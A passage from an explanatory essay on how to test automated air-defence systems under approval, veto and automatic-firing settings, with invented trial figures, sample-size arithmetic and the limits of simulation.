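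Such a trial might use 100 different raids, each with eight hostile drones and four harmless aircraft, such as a friendly drone without IFF, a helicopter, a transport with a dead transponder and a light civilian aeroplane. Testers run each raid three times, with different crews so that nobody remembers the answers, and vary the order of the settings so that practice doesn't favour one of them. They use the same software version throughout. They never launch an interceptor at an aircraft with people in it, and treat the system's launch command as the shot. Independent referees score the results, using each aircraft's own position reports to establish its true identity.

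Here are invented results for 800 hostile drones and 400 harmless aircraft under each setting.

| | Hostile drones that got through | Shots at harmless aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 80 | 6 |
| Veto | 48 | 10 |
| Automatic firing | 40 | 20 |

As before, the choice depends on how bad a wrong shot is compared with a drone getting through. Moving from automatic firing to veto lets 8 more drones through and prevents 10 wrong shots, so it is worthwhile if a wrong shot is more than 0.8 times as bad as a drone getting through. Moving from veto to approval lets 32 more through and prevents 4 wrong shots, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong shot is more than 8 times as bad. The trial doesn't measure how bad one is relative to the other, so someone has to judge that, preferably before the results are known.

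A comparison of this kind needs fewer runs than proving that a system is very safe. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between wrongful-shot rates of 5 and 1.5 per cent, testers need about 400 harmless aircraft under each setting. That difference matches the gap between automatic firing and approval in the table, and an officer who stopped 70 per cent of wrong shots, as the West Point figures roughly suggested, would produce it. The smaller gap between approval and veto, 1.5 against 2.5 per cent, is harder to detect and requires about 3,000 harmless aircraft under each setting, or a test with more difficult cases.

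Testers can deliberately include more of the difficult cases and correct for this afterwards:

overall rate = sum over all situations of (share of real flights in that situation × wrongful-shot rate in it)

If one friendly flight in 100 has a dead transponder, and the system fires at 2 per cent of such aircraft in the test, these cases add 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate of firing at friendly aircraft. Estimating that from ordinary flights would take thousands of runs, while a few hundred runs with the transponder deliberately turned off give a usable figure. The method works only if testers think of each situation and know how common it is. The combination of faults and mistakes on USS Gettysburg, for example, would have been hard to predict.

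Armed forces could also collect much of this evidence from exercises they already hold. The software can record each request for approval, the officer's answer and how long the answer took, and referees can add what the aircraft really was. Each request then shows approximately what the system would have done on automatic, although a real launch would have changed the rest of the raid. Each answer shows whether the officer improved on the system's choice. Testing supervision by veto would still require separate runs. The extra cost looks modest, since NATO's events in Romania and Latvia already had target drones, crews and, in August, people measuring performance.

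### How far simulation can fill the gap

Simulation removes the worst practical obstacles. Testers can include an airliner in a simulated raid without putting anyone at risk, and they can repeat exactly the same raid under each setting. Software alone can run through 100,000 raids quickly. With people at the consoles, raids run in real time, but 3,000 ten-minute raids take only 500 hours. Many armies could divide that among ten crews, at 50 hours each.

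Recorded data from real flights make the simulation more realistic. Northrop's years of live-fire data could be used this way if the company set aside recordings it had not used for training. A recording can test whether software labels an aircraft correctly. It is less useful for testing what happens next, because a recorded aircraft doesn't turn away or answer the radio when the crew acts differently.

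Error rates measured in a simulation depend on how realistic the simulation is. DASH 3 mostly left weather to the staff, and the simulated attacks in the study by Volkov and colleagues did not include misidentified civilian aircraft. Programmers can include only faults they know about. Crews also know that nobody will die, which may make them quicker to fire or less likely to take the exercise seriously.

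These limits can be put into numbers. The true rate of wrongful shots can't exceed

rate in the simulation + share of real raids that the simulator gets wrong

If a system makes no errors in 100,000 simulated raids, its error rate in simulation is below about 0.003 per cent. But if the simulator misrepresents one real raid in 100, the error rate in real raids could be about 1 per cent, and running another million simulated raids would not lower that figure.

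The second term has to come from live flights. Testers could fly 50 raids, simulate the same 50 and compare the results. If all 50 matched, the simulator could still be wrong about nearly 6 per cent of raids, by the same formula as before. Getting that figure below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 matched live flights, and simulation was supposed to make that many unnecessary. Testers could justify fewer flights by arguing that most mismatches are harmless. If at most one in ten could lead to a wrongful shot, 50 matched raids would lower the limit to about 0.6 per cent, and 300 would lower it to about 0.1 per cent. The one-in-ten figure is an engineering judgment, which testers can check only by examining the mismatches they find.
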